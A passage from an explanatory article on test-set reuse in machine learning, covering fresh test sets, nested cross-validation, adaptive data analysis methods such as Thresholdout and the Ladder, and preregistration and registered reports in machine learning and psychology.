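Someone else can enforce the rule by withholding the test labels from the people building the models. Kaggle releases the public and private test items together, without labels, so contestants submit predictions for all of them without knowing which ones count toward the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues note that contestants can still study the unlabeled private items and adapt their models to them. *Position: AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that traditional benchmarks are no longer adequate for evaluating generative models and that competitions are the best way to do it.

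A private test set prevents a contestant's own choices from inflating her final score, but the organizers then pick the highest score among all the contestants. The winner's private score will therefore still be too high on average, as it would be for the best-scoring model in any list fixed in advance. A company that plans to use the winning model would need to test it again on new data.

Hidden labels protect the scores calculated with them, but researchers also report results on public validation data after tuning on it, and those results aren't protected. Fregonara and colleagues found that the validation data is named "test" in the published code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE.

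### Replacing a worn-out test set

Outside universities, teams often refresh their test sets continually and move the old items into the training data, according to *train test split*. They can also keep an old test set as a validation set and look at it as often as they like. The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a team that wants to know whether its new model is better has to score the previous model on them too. Recht's group changed ImageNet accuracy by about 14 points just by choosing different correctly labeled photographs.

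*Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes ease.ml/meter, software that signals when a team should replace its data. Developers can study the validation set freely, but the software encrypts the test set so that only the people who label the data can read it. For each new model, the software shows developers the approximate gap between the validation and test scores. A large gap suggests they have overfitted to the validation set and need a new one.

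That feedback also gives developers a little information about the test set, so the test set becomes less reliable with repeated use even though they never see its items. The software tracks how far the test score could be from the true value and prompts the team for new test data when it can no longer guarantee that the score is as accurate as they requested. The guarantee assumes that nobody passes test items to the developers by other means, such as email.

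### How many examples fresh test sets require

Hubis and colleagues compare their method with two simple calculations. Suppose a researcher wants the scores of T models all to be within ε of their true accuracies, with probability at least 1 − δ. If she chooses all the models in advance, the guarantee for a fixed list applies, ε = √( ln(2T/δ) / (2n) ). Solving it for n, the number of test items, gives

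n = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For 100 models, a margin of two points and 95% confidence, the researcher needs about 10,400 examples. This is ln(2T/δ), which is ln 4,000 or about 8.29, divided by 2ε², which is 0.0008.

If she chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, this formula no longer applies to a shared test set. But it does apply if she collects a fresh test set after each choice, because each model is then independent of the items that will test it. To keep the total probability of failure below δ, she allows each test set a probability of δ/T. One model with that stricter limit needs ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²) examples, the same number as before, and she has to collect that many T times:

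total = T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For 100 models, the total is about 1.04 million photographs. If labeling one photograph takes 10 seconds, labeling the fixed list takes 29 hours and labeling the fresh test sets takes 2,880 hours, or almost a year and a half of 40-hour weeks.

| Plan, for a margin of two points at 95% confidence | Test examples |
| --- | --- |
| One model, chosen before the test | 4,600 |
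| 100 models, all chosen in advance | 10,400 |
| Five successive models, with a fresh test set for each | 33,100 |
| 100 successive models, with a fresh test set for each | 1.04 million |

A three-way split removes the need for most of these test examples. The researcher can develop 100 versions using validation scores and test only the last one, which takes 4,600 test examples plus a validation set. She has no guarantee for the other 99 scores, but she rarely needs one. A company that releases five versions of a product might want a reliable score for each, and could collect fresh data for five tests more easily than for 100. A method from Hubis and colleagues can sometimes reduce the number of examples needed for repeated testing by a factor of 10 by controlling what developers learn from each test.

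### Nested cross-validation

Few medical researchers can recruit 4,600 patients for a test set. Nested cross-validation lets them use every patient for both training and testing while keeping the two roles separate. With 100 patients and 10 possible settings, a program could work as follows:

1. Divide the patients into five groups of 20 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 80 patients into five groups of 16. For each setting, train on four of these groups and test on the fifth, until every group has served as the test.
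3. Choose the setting with the best average score and train a model with it on all 80 patients.
4. Score that model on the 20 patients set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other groups of 20 set aside, and average the five scores.

Each round trains 51 models (10 settings times five groups, plus the model in step 3), for 255 in all. The chosen settings may differ between rounds, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, when it learns from 80 patients. To get a single model for use in a clinic, the researcher runs the tuning once more on all 100 patients. The Edinburgh notes warn beginners that doing all this carefully can be "a confusing and costly mess", and recommend finding a problem with more data.

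The method works because the 20 patients in step 4 had no influence on the model tested on them. The program chooses again in every round, using only the other 80 patients and keeping nothing from earlier rounds. In Varma and Simon's simulations with pure noise, this removed the inflation from tuning.

A person can't repeat her choices in this way. Suppose a researcher looks at results from 80 patients in the first round and decides to smooth their brain scans. In the second round, 20 of those patients become the test group. She would have to decide about smoothing again as if she had never seen their results, but she already believes smoothing helps. In practice, she would probably decide once, using all 100 patients, and let the program repeat only the choice of settings. The final score would then include any inflation from her choice to smooth.

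If a researcher changes how she prepares the scans because the nested score was disappointing, and keeps the change if the new score is better, she is using the nested score as a validation score, even if she reruns the whole procedure after the change.

*The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* gives an example of why a researcher can't unlearn what they see in a holdout. A developer learns from the holdout that a model often confuses two classes, "So Ready" and "Arrow", then inspects both classes and adds a rhythmic feature. Deleting the holdout afterwards would leave that feature in place. Automated records may not reveal the problem. In the same project, an integrity check passed because both values it compared came from the same contaminated calculation.

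Five researchers could each work on one round of cross-validation without seeing the patient data set aside for that round, but few projects could afford five researchers. AI agents are easier to reset between rounds. Beckham recommends that one person working by hand keep a test set entirely outside the cross-validation.

### The dispute over looking only once

Benjamin Recht thinks researchers worry too much about reusing test data. In his blog post *Machine Learning has a validity problem*, he calls the warning against reusing a test set "mostly wrong". In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) tells readers to use a test set to select among models that fit the training data well. In another post, he lists the rule against checking a holdout too often among the "terrible advice" he learned in his first machine learning class. He recommends collecting as much data as possible,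 splitting it into training and test sets, finding many models that fit the training set perfectly, and choosing the one with the lowest test error. He says this approach has worked since 1962.

The rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle competitions support him, at least for large data sets. Roelofs and colleagues, including Recht, doubted that limiting reuse makes results more reliable. Moritz Hardt writes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that statistics prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet, where they drove progress for years. Strictly limiting researchers to one look at the test data would have made such open competition much harder. Hardt nonetheless considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

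Recht's procedure chooses a model but does not give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, so in the usual terminology his test set is a validation set. This may be enough for someone who only wants the best available model, but someone deciding whether that model is good enough to use also needs an unbiased estimate. *train test split* criticizes Recht on this point. It reports first-hand experience of many cases outside research where test data that closely matched real use predicted performance very well, so inflation in the score would matter. In 43% of runs of its simulation with 100 test items, the best of 24 models appeared at least two points better than it really was.

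According to Fregonara and colleagues, reusing test data to choose between models is safe when the difference between the models' true accuracies is larger than the difference in their luck on the test set. Whether this holds depends heavily on the number of test items. Suppose one model is truly one percentage point more accurate than another, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, about the same as for the image classifiers that Mania and colleagues studied. On 10,000 photographs, with accuracies near 95%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the better model will almost always score higher. On 100 patients, with accuracies near 75%, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the better model will score higher only about 60% of the time.

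Small medical contests are poor evidence for Recht's view because their scores are noisy. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* describes a Kaggle contest on lung cancer, with at most 1,000 test cases, in which the improvements were smaller than the noise. Another contest, on schizophrenia, had 120 test cases, so an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

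Reusing test data is also fairer when everyone does it, as the nearly unchanged rankings in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments suggest. But they cite another 2026 study in which researchers deliberately tuned one model on test data, and it reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. They want researchers who tune on a test set to admit it, so that others can compare models tuned the same way. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, advocates only one mandate, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. Openness would help readers see how researchers used a test set, but published code normally omits discarded versions.

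The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a photo-sorting program turns out to be two percentage points worse than its developers reported, they can replace it. A hospital that expects a diagnostic model to be right for 82% of patients, but gets 75%, will misdiagnose seven more patients in every hundred than it planned for, and may not find out for years. A developer with 60,000 labeled photographs can easily set aside 5,000 of them as an untouched test set.

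When data are scarce, a score on unseen data can have a larger typical error than an inflated score. If a researcher with 100 patients keeps 20 of them unseen, her one test score will have a standard error of 9.7 points at an accuracy of 75%. If she instead scores 10 equally good, independent models on all 100 patients and reports the best score, it will be 6.7 points too high on average, but its typical error will be only about seven points.

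The advantage reverses when someone combines many studies. Averaging 50 unbiased scores, each from a group of 20 patients, cancels most of the chance error and leaves a standard error of 1.4 points. An average of 50 inflated scores would still be 6.7 points too high. A single researcher may therefore gain precision by breaking the one-look rule, but readers who rely on a whole field's results are better off if everyone follows it.

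## Limiting what each look at the test data reveals

A researcher who keeps her test set unseen until the end gets one score she can trust. If she needs more than one, she can leave the test set with a third party, such as a competition organizer or a computer program, that answers queries about it but limits how much each answer reveals. Computer scientists have studied how to do this since about 2014, under the name adaptive data analysis. Their methods can keep a large test set reliable for many more queries, but they help little with a small one.

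### Hiding the influence of each item

The leaf researcher's score was too high because her choices depended on which 400 leaves happened to be in the test set. If replacing any one of those leaves would have barely changed the answers she received, her final model could have done only slightly better on the test leaves than on others.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues made this idea precise with differential privacy, a definition from privacy research. It applies to methods that include some randomness in their answers about a data set. A method is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in the data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. When ε is 0.02, for example, the replacement makes no outcome more than about 2% likelier. A researcher can't weaken this guarantee by combining or analyzing the answers, because whatever she does with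 them depends on the data only through the answers. Each further answer adds its own ε to the total, however she chose the question.

This limits overfitting. If someone had swapped one photograph in the test set for a new one before the researcher began, the probability of her ending up with any given model would have changed by a factor of at most e^ε. The chance that her final model is right about a photograph in the test set is therefore at most e^ε times its true accuracy, the chance that it is right about a photograph outside the set. If the total ε is 0.02 and the true accuracy is 80%, her model's score on the test set can average at most 81.6%. Dwork and colleagues proved the stronger result that large errors are also rare.

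The simplest way to make a score private is to add random noise to it. One item changes a score on n items by at most 1/n, so noise on the scale of 1/(εn) is enough to hide that change. For a single look with an ε of 0.02, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points on 10,000 photographs, but it would have one of 18 points on the leaf researcher's 400, which would make the score useless.

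With more looks, each answer needs more noise to keep the total ε small. Under a sharper rule for adding up the ε values, which allows a tiny chance of failure, the total for k looks grows roughly with √k instead of k. If the researcher can accept an error of τ, each look can then have an ε of about τ/√k, which requires noise of about √k/(τn). The noise must also stay below τ, so she can have about (τ²n)² looks. With exact scores, the worst-case error of √(k/n) allows only τ²n looks, so adding noise squares the number she can have. The table shows the results for an error of five points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

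| Test items | Looks with exact scores | Looks with noisy scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 625 |
| 50,000 | 125 | about 15,600 |

### Thresholdout

Noise on every answer is wasteful if most of the researcher's models haven't overfitted. The same group presented a more economical program, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The researcher can study the training set as much as she likes but can't see the holdout. The program starts with a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget, which is a whole number. For each model she submits, it takes these steps:

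1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add random noise to the threshold. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the result, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

In step 3, the researcher learns only that her training score was about right. She gets a number from the holdout only in step 4, and the budget limits how often this can happen. Step 3 also needs noise, because with an exact threshold she could learn a holdout score by finding which models just pass.

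The guarantee holds however the researcher bases her choices on earlier answers. She picks an acceptable error τ. With high probability, every answer is within τ of the true value as long as the number of models whose training scores are off by more than τ/2 stays below the budget. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, so the number of questions she can ask is exponential in the holdout size, provided that the number of overfitted models stays below roughly the square of that size.

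The constants in the proof are very large. The formula requires about 345 million holdout examples for 100 questions, a budget of 10, an error of two points and 95% confidence. Collecting a fresh test set for each of the 100 models would take 1.04 million examples in total. Under the formula, Thresholdout needs fewer examples than fresh test sets only after about 32,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use, and they used less noise and a smaller holdout in their own experiment than the proof requires.

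Thresholdout is also less useful for models that get nearly all their training examples right, as large neural networks often do. The leaf researcher's network might score 99% on the training set and 80% on the holdout. The gap would exceed the threshold every time, so every question would use up some of the budget. The guarantee would still hold if she replaced the training score with any other estimate, such as a score from a separate validation set. That would save budget but require more data.

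### Ten thousand useless variables

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data, in an experiment modeled on Freedman's. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had random values for 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label chosen by a coin toss, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%.

A simulated analyst followed a common strategy. She measured how strongly each variable correlated with the label and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the training set and the holdout and was at least one standard error from zero in each. She then let the kept variables with the strongest training correlations vote on the label. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets. An analyst who trusted the holdout would have concluded that the classifier worked.

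We can calculate the size of the error from the selection rule. A useless variable passes with a probability of 2 × 0.159², or 5%, so about 500 of the 10,000 get through. Their correlations with the holdout labels average 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Summing the 500 variables gives a total advantage of 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The advantage is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63% on the holdout. A majority vote among random guesses produces the same kind of error, with submissions combined instead of variables.

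When the analyst checked the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, her classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. A useless variable's training and holdout correlations differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout usually returned the training value, and her choice of variables depended little on the holdout. The accuracy it reported for the final classifier could still be off by up to four points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever that score is within four points of the holdout score.

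In a second version, 20 of the variables were slightly related to the label, and a classifier using only those 20 could reach 60.6% accuracy. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier. But each useful variable had a correlation about six standard errors above zero, so this was an easy test. It does not show whether a researcher could still detect the small improvements that make up much of ordinary model development.

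### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard needs less information than Thresholdout provides, because it only has to show the best score so far, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this fact to limit what it reveals. It publishes a submission's score only if that score beats the published best by more than a fixed step, η, and it rounds the published score to a multiple of η. Otherwise, the leaderboard doesn't change.

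Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a leaderboard with a step of η can change at most about 1/η times. A list of which submissions changed it, and to what values, describes everything the contestants have learned from it. Such a list takes about log(kn)/η bits for k submissions and n test items, so applying the union bound to all possible lists gives an error bound of about √(log(kn) / (ηn)). A larger step reduces this error but lets the published score lag further behind the true best. The two errors are equal when η is about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), which is also the Ladder's overall error rate.

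For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test items, the 95% guarantees are as follows.

| Feedback | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| None until the end, with all models fixed in advance | 2.3 points |
| The Ladder, with a step of five points | 16 points |
| A full score for every submission | 68 points |

Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below about √(log k / n), even if contestants choose all their models in advance. The Ladder limits the extra inflation from adaptive choices, but the best of k models still benefits from ordinary luck.

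A five-point step would hide nearly all the progress in a mature competition, so Blum and Hardt designed a version that calculates the step from the submissions' results. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item and publishes the score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. Two similar models disagree on few items, so a small improvement can be enough. This version has no formal guarantee, because the standard error assumes that nobody chose the submission using the test data.

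The leaf researcher's four scores show how this rule works on a small test set. Suppose any two of her versions disagree on 40 of the 400 photographs. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, or just over six photographs. Her second version got only six more photographs right than the first, so the leaderboard would have stayed at 79.0% and she would have had no reason to keep the closer cropping. But if a later version still got 328 right, the leaderboard would have shown 82.0%, two points too high.

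In simulations with 4,000 public labels, the majority vote gained no more against this version of the Ladder than the luck of the best single list would explain. Random lists set new records less and less often, so the contestant soon stopped receiving useful feedback. Blum and Hardt then used this version to recompute the leaderboards of the photo quality competition. Among the top 10 entries, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and fifth to seventh changed order on the public one. None of the changes was statistically significant. The contestants had hardly overfitted in the first place, so this test shows that the Ladder would not have disrupted an honest competition, but not that it would have protected a less honest one.

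### A stronger attack, and added noise

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a way for a contestant to keep getting feedback from the leaderboard. Suppose she already knows the answers to some easy questions. She gets them wrong on purpose at first, then corrects a few more with each submission. Every submission can then beat the last record, even if she guesses at random on the hard questions. When the leaderboard publishes the new score, she subtracts the gain from the easy questions and learns how well her guesses did.

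Hardt's answer was the Shaky Ladder, which adds noise to each comparison and to each published score. With n test items, its error shrinks as n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms, compared with n^(−1/3) for the Ladder. Halving the error takes eight times as many test items with the Ladder, 5.7 times with the Shaky Ladder and four times for a fixed list of models. Hardt proved that no leaderboard can beat n^(−1/3) if its published scores stay close to the actual scores on the test data, so the noise is needed to beat that rate. He also showed that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would solve a harder problem on which researchers had long been stuck.

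In his simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n prevented most of the damage from the majority vote. For a test set of 10,000 items, that is three percentage points, at least six times the standard error of a score. An organizer who expects no attacks may reasonably decide that this much noise hurts honest contestants too much.

Contestants can also open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for the Ladder that requires test data in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Someone with 10 accounts could therefore make the organizer collect 10 times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

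### The limit of about n² questions

The number of looks in the noisy-score calculation, (τ²n)², grows with the square of the test set's size. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first result suggesting that researchers could not improve on this much, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014). Thomas Steinke and Ullman then proved a nearly optimal version in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), which shows that no efficient program can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions from n items if standard encryption methods are secure.

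In the proofs, an opponent who knows the population the data came from sends encrypted questions to a program that answers them using a sample. Each item in the population has its own key, and the program has keys only for the items in its sample. It can therefore decrypt how a question applies to those items but not to any others, so it can't work out the true answer from the question itself. From the answers to enough such questions, the opponent learns which items are in the sample and then asks a question on which the sample is badly misleading.

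A program with unlimited computing time could do better. Dwork and colleagues describe one that can answer a nearly exponential number of questions, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible items. If each item has 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^100 possible items.

Cohen and colleagues used a different attack to show in 2026 that a program without randomness fails after about n questions. Their opponent works out how the program would respond for every possible test set, then picks a question for which any accurate answer rules out a sizable share of those sets. After about n log n questions, the opponent knows the test set and can submit a model that has memorized it. But against an opponent with limited computing power, a program can extract a few random bits from the test data and stretch them into enough noise for about n² questions.

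Thresholdout and the Ladder get around the n² limit by not giving a separate estimate for every question. The limit is also unlikely to matter much in practice, because nobody working by hand will ask 100 million questions of a test set with 10,000 items, and ordinary researchers do not write their questions in code. Two more serious obstacles are the large constants and the assumption that the researcher learns about the holdout only through the gatekeeper's answers.

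That assumption fails for any data set that researchers can download with its labels. It can also fail in a small laboratory, where the person who builds the models may have collected the data. If the leaf researcher has looked through her test photographs and removed some blurred ones that her model got wrong, Thresholdout will compute its answers from the reduced set without counting that choice against her budget. Strictly withholding the test data also has a drawback, because developers often get their best ideas from looking at a model's mistakes, and neither program shows them any.

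### A meter for development teams

The software ease.ml/meter is an attempt to turn this theory into a working tool. It shows developers roughly how far their validation and test scores differ. In the version Hubis and colleagues use as their main example, the display has five levels, one of which covers a gap of zero to five points.

Each look gives one of five possible readings, so the developers might reach about 5^T different models over T rounds, and this number determines how large the test set must be. A second version, the incremental meter, shows only the largest gap so far. Its reading can never fall, which leaves far fewer possible sequences of readings. The table gives the number of test examples needed for 10 successive models, with a margin of one point and 99% confidence.

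| Feedback from the test set | Test examples |
| --- | --- |
| None, with all 10 models fixed in advance | 38,000 |
| The largest gap so far, in five levels | 67,000 |
| The gap for each model, in five levels | 108,000 |
| A fresh test set for each model | 380,000 |

The saving comes entirely from giving developers less detail. If the software displayed exact scores, the same calculation would require about 700,000 examples, which is more than fresh test sets would need.

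Hubis and colleagues replayed the histories of two finished projects, each with eight versions, through the software. One project detected emotions in text messages and the other identified relations between concepts in scientific papers. With a one-point margin and 90% confidence, the standard meter would have required 80,000 labeled test examples and the incremental one 50,000. At 10 seconds per label, 80,000 would take one person 222 hours. That is a lot of work for eight versions of a model, though a company might pay for it. The replays can't show how the developers would have behaved if they had seen the meter instead of full scores.

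The software assumes that a team can draw new examples whenever it needs them and that the source of the data doesn't change. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption often fails in medicine.

### Methods from 2026

Allouah and Duchi, who showed that a benchmark with many task scores offers many records to break, recently designed a Ladder for such benchmarks. It adds noise and keeps a model's scores only if they clearly improve the best result under some weighting of the tasks. Allouah and Duchi proved that the test set it needs is close to the smallest possible, although its size still rises steeply with the number of tasks.

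Other researchers have studied AI agents that modify themselves, which can follow a strict rule about feedback more easily than people can. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* describes a method that reveals to the agent only whether each change was accepted, and that requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In 30 runs with 2,000 test items, the method accepted about three changes per run, all of them real improvements. Accepting the best scorer in each round led to 13 changes per run, nearly a fifth of them useless or harmful. Both rules led to about the same final accuracy, so the main benefit of the stricter rule was that each accepted change was more trustworthy.

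*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids reusing test data. Its method fixes each proposed update before its test sample is collected and prohibits repeated inspection of that sample.

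## Preregistration and blind analysis

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit what a researcher learns from each score, but they do not restrict her choice of exclusions, metric or baseline. Preregistration covers those choices too, because she records her analysis plan in a dated public record before she sees the relevant results. Physicists use a related method, blind analysis, in which they work on altered data and see the true result only after they have finalized their procedure.

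### How an advance plan removes forking paths

In the earlier example of a math test taken by Democrats and Republicans, testing whichever sex showed the stronger pattern raised the researcher's false-positive rate to 9.75%. If she registers a test of the men's results before seeing any data, she will run it whatever the women's results look like. Only a chance pattern among the men can then produce a false positive, so the rate is 5%. She might have run the same test and gotten the same p-value without registering it, but different data could then have led her to test the women instead.

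The same reasoning applies to models. If a researcher chooses her model before any scores exist, her choice is independent of the chance errors in those scores, so Russo and Zou's upper limit on the average inflation is zero.

To prevent inflation, a preregistered plan has to lead to a single result. If a researcher registers 10 models, scores them all and reports the best, luck will still inflate her score even though she followed the plan. Readers will at least know that she tried 10.

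### A plan for a predictive model

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part preregistration form for machine learning. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, the input features, the data split, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. She may check the data for missing or miscoded values beforehand, but not for relationships between the features and the outcome. After choosing a model but before testing it, she records how she trained it and whether she has ever had access to the test data.

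Between the two parts, she can try as many models as she likes on the validation data. She can also change her earlier answers if she reports the changes in the second part. In the sample answers, for a model that predicts who survived the Titanic, the researcher reports dropping sex and age from the features.

Hofman and colleagues use earlier research on how often people repost a social media message to show why the question and metric need to be fixed in advance. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Both results might hold up on new data, so this isn't overfitting, but a researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the more flattering result.

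The form asks about the computing budget only in the second part, after tuning is over. It would be safer to set a limit at the start, for the baseline as well as the new model. Otherwise a researcher who is disappointed by her model's small lead can keep tuning it until the lead grows. For the leaf researcher, a short plan might look like this:

| Item | Registered plan |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Does adding rotated copies of the training photographs improve accuracy? |
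| Data split | 1,600 existing photographs for training and 400 for validation; 1,000 new ones from the same orchards for testing, with labels kept by a colleague |
| Exclusions | Remove a test photograph only if two people who have seen no predictions both find it too blurred to judge |
| Metric | Share of photographs classified correctly |
| Baseline | The same network without rotated copies |
| Tuning budget | 20 random combinations of settings for each version, keeping the one with the best validation score |
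| Comparison to report | The difference in test accuracy between the two chosen models, computed once, with a 95% interval |
| Conclusion | Claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero |

Writing this down lets her check whether the test is large enough. If the two models disagree on 10% of the photographs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.10 / 1,000), or one point. A true improvement of one point would then meet her condition only about 17% of the time. To raise that to 80%, she would need about 7,850 test photographs.

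### Six students try the form

Hofman and colleagues tested the form on six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to a plan instead of listing options. One wanted to register two versions of the task, and another was undecided between two ways of filling in missing answers. A student who had registered a plan to fill them in with the average later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan.

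At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy were lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as shrinking the model or trying other settings and features. Two of them also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration, which would defeat its purpose.

All but one of the students saw benefits in the form. The trial had no comparison group and its questions were about a hypothetical situation, so it can't show how much inflation the form would prevent. But half the students still didn't see why they should use the test set only once, even though they had just filled in a form designed to protect it.

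### Workshops that accepted papers without results

A researcher who keeps to her plan may end up with a negative result that no journal will publish. A registered report avoids this by holding peer review before the experiment. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, a journal reviews the plan and, if it approves, promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers must follow the agreed methods and get the editor's approval for even minor changes. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

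Machine learning researchers tried something similar, first in a small computer vision trial in 2019 and then in workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2020 and 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, who organized the 2021 event, argued in *The pre-registration workshop* that rewarding researchers for beating the best published score leads them to leave out negative results, which other groups then waste time rediscovering. Reviewers judged the reasoning and the experimental design because there were no results to compare.

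According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the workshop's guide for participants, proposals could be up to five pages long. Researchers had until the following spring to submit their results, and a second review checked that they had tried in good faith to carry out the plan. The 2021 workshop accepted 10 proposals. The 2020 proceedings, edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, contain 23 papers.

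These workshops showed that the format can work in machine learning, but they were tiny compared with the field, and their participants were volunteers. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI publication venues still do not require preregistration and recommends that they start.

### Positive results in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers, all in psychology. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

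The 96% figure is suspicious by itself, because even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting each effect would produce only 80% positive results. But bias may not explain the whole gap between the two groups, since researchers may choose registered reports for claims they doubt, such as earlier findings they want to check. Scheel and colleagues called a reduction in publication bias or false positives a "plausible factor". In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found that fewer hypotheses were supported in the registered reports, but said the cause needed more research.

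*Registered reports* compared the registered papers in a journal that published studies of psychic powers with the journal's other papers. In the registered papers, 8.4% of hypothesis tests (11 of 131) were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% (66 of 232) in the others. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% should be significant by chance. The rate in the registered papers is consistent with 5%, given its margin of error of 4.0% to 16.8%, but the rate in the others is far higher. A difference in topics did not explain the gap.

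Preregistration without a promise to publish may do less. The average share of positive results was 69% in 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68% in 193 similar unregistered ones, none of them registered reports. A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its result is negative. Many of the plans may also have left researchers plenty of freedom.

### Vague plans and broken ones

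Some preregistrations are so unclear that readers can't agree on what they predict. O'Mahony cites a study in which people counting the hypotheses in preregistrations agreed as little as 14% of the time. A vague plan still lets researchers choose among analyses after seeing the data, while making the result look more trustworthy.

Researchers also depart from clear plans. The psychologist Peter Clayson and his team examined 385 preregistered EEG studies, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60% of the registered details. Clayson thinks busy researchers fail to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and he doesn't suspect fraud. But nobody knows how much difference many of these changes make.

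A change of plan can be justified. If the leaf researcher discovers that a camera fault has ruined 50 test photographs, she should remove them and say so. Readers can then judge whether her reason for removing them was independent of the model's score. To do this, they have to compare the paper with the plan, which reviewers may not have time to do.

### Registering experiments that cost a dollar

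*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends preregistration to studies that treat language models like participants in psychology experiments. Her simulation tested anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimates toward it. She varied the model, the prompt and other choices to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse.

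Some economists have argued that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can easily search for a version that works. She could try 100 prompts in 50 minutes for $100, then register the winner as if it were her first idea. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. A dishonest researcher can lie, but she would be making a specific false statement that her records could contradict.

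Rerunning the winning prompt after registration would remove the effect of luck in the model's earlier responses, but it would not make the prompt typical, so the researcher could still draw too broad a conclusion from it. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of prompts and models in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, used an AI agent to test whether ideas from physics could help shrink language models. Before collecting data, he committed his predictions and his rules for abandoning an idea to a public code repository. For example, he predicted a correlation of at least 0.65 between how surprising a word is and how much storage it needs, and the measured correlation was 0.016. Of the 18 finished studies, 17 had negative results, and he reported that total instead of only the success.

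Lu's experience also shows that a registered plan can still rely on a faulty measurement. One check passed with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 after he excluded meaningless filler, which had made up most of the data in a related experiment. He had also designed a program to block publication of any study that had not been registered beforehand, but he found no evidence that anyone had ever connected it, so the dates in the repository were the only safeguard.

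In another project, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), researchers registered a plan before every paid experiment, including what they would conclude from a null or unwelcome result. They report two conclusions they would have preferred not to reach. These examples show that some AI researchers will publish registered failures, but not how often someone runs a registered experiment several times and reports the best run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that preregistration commits researchers to a plan but does not control how they carry it out.

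### Exploration, weak tests and familiar data

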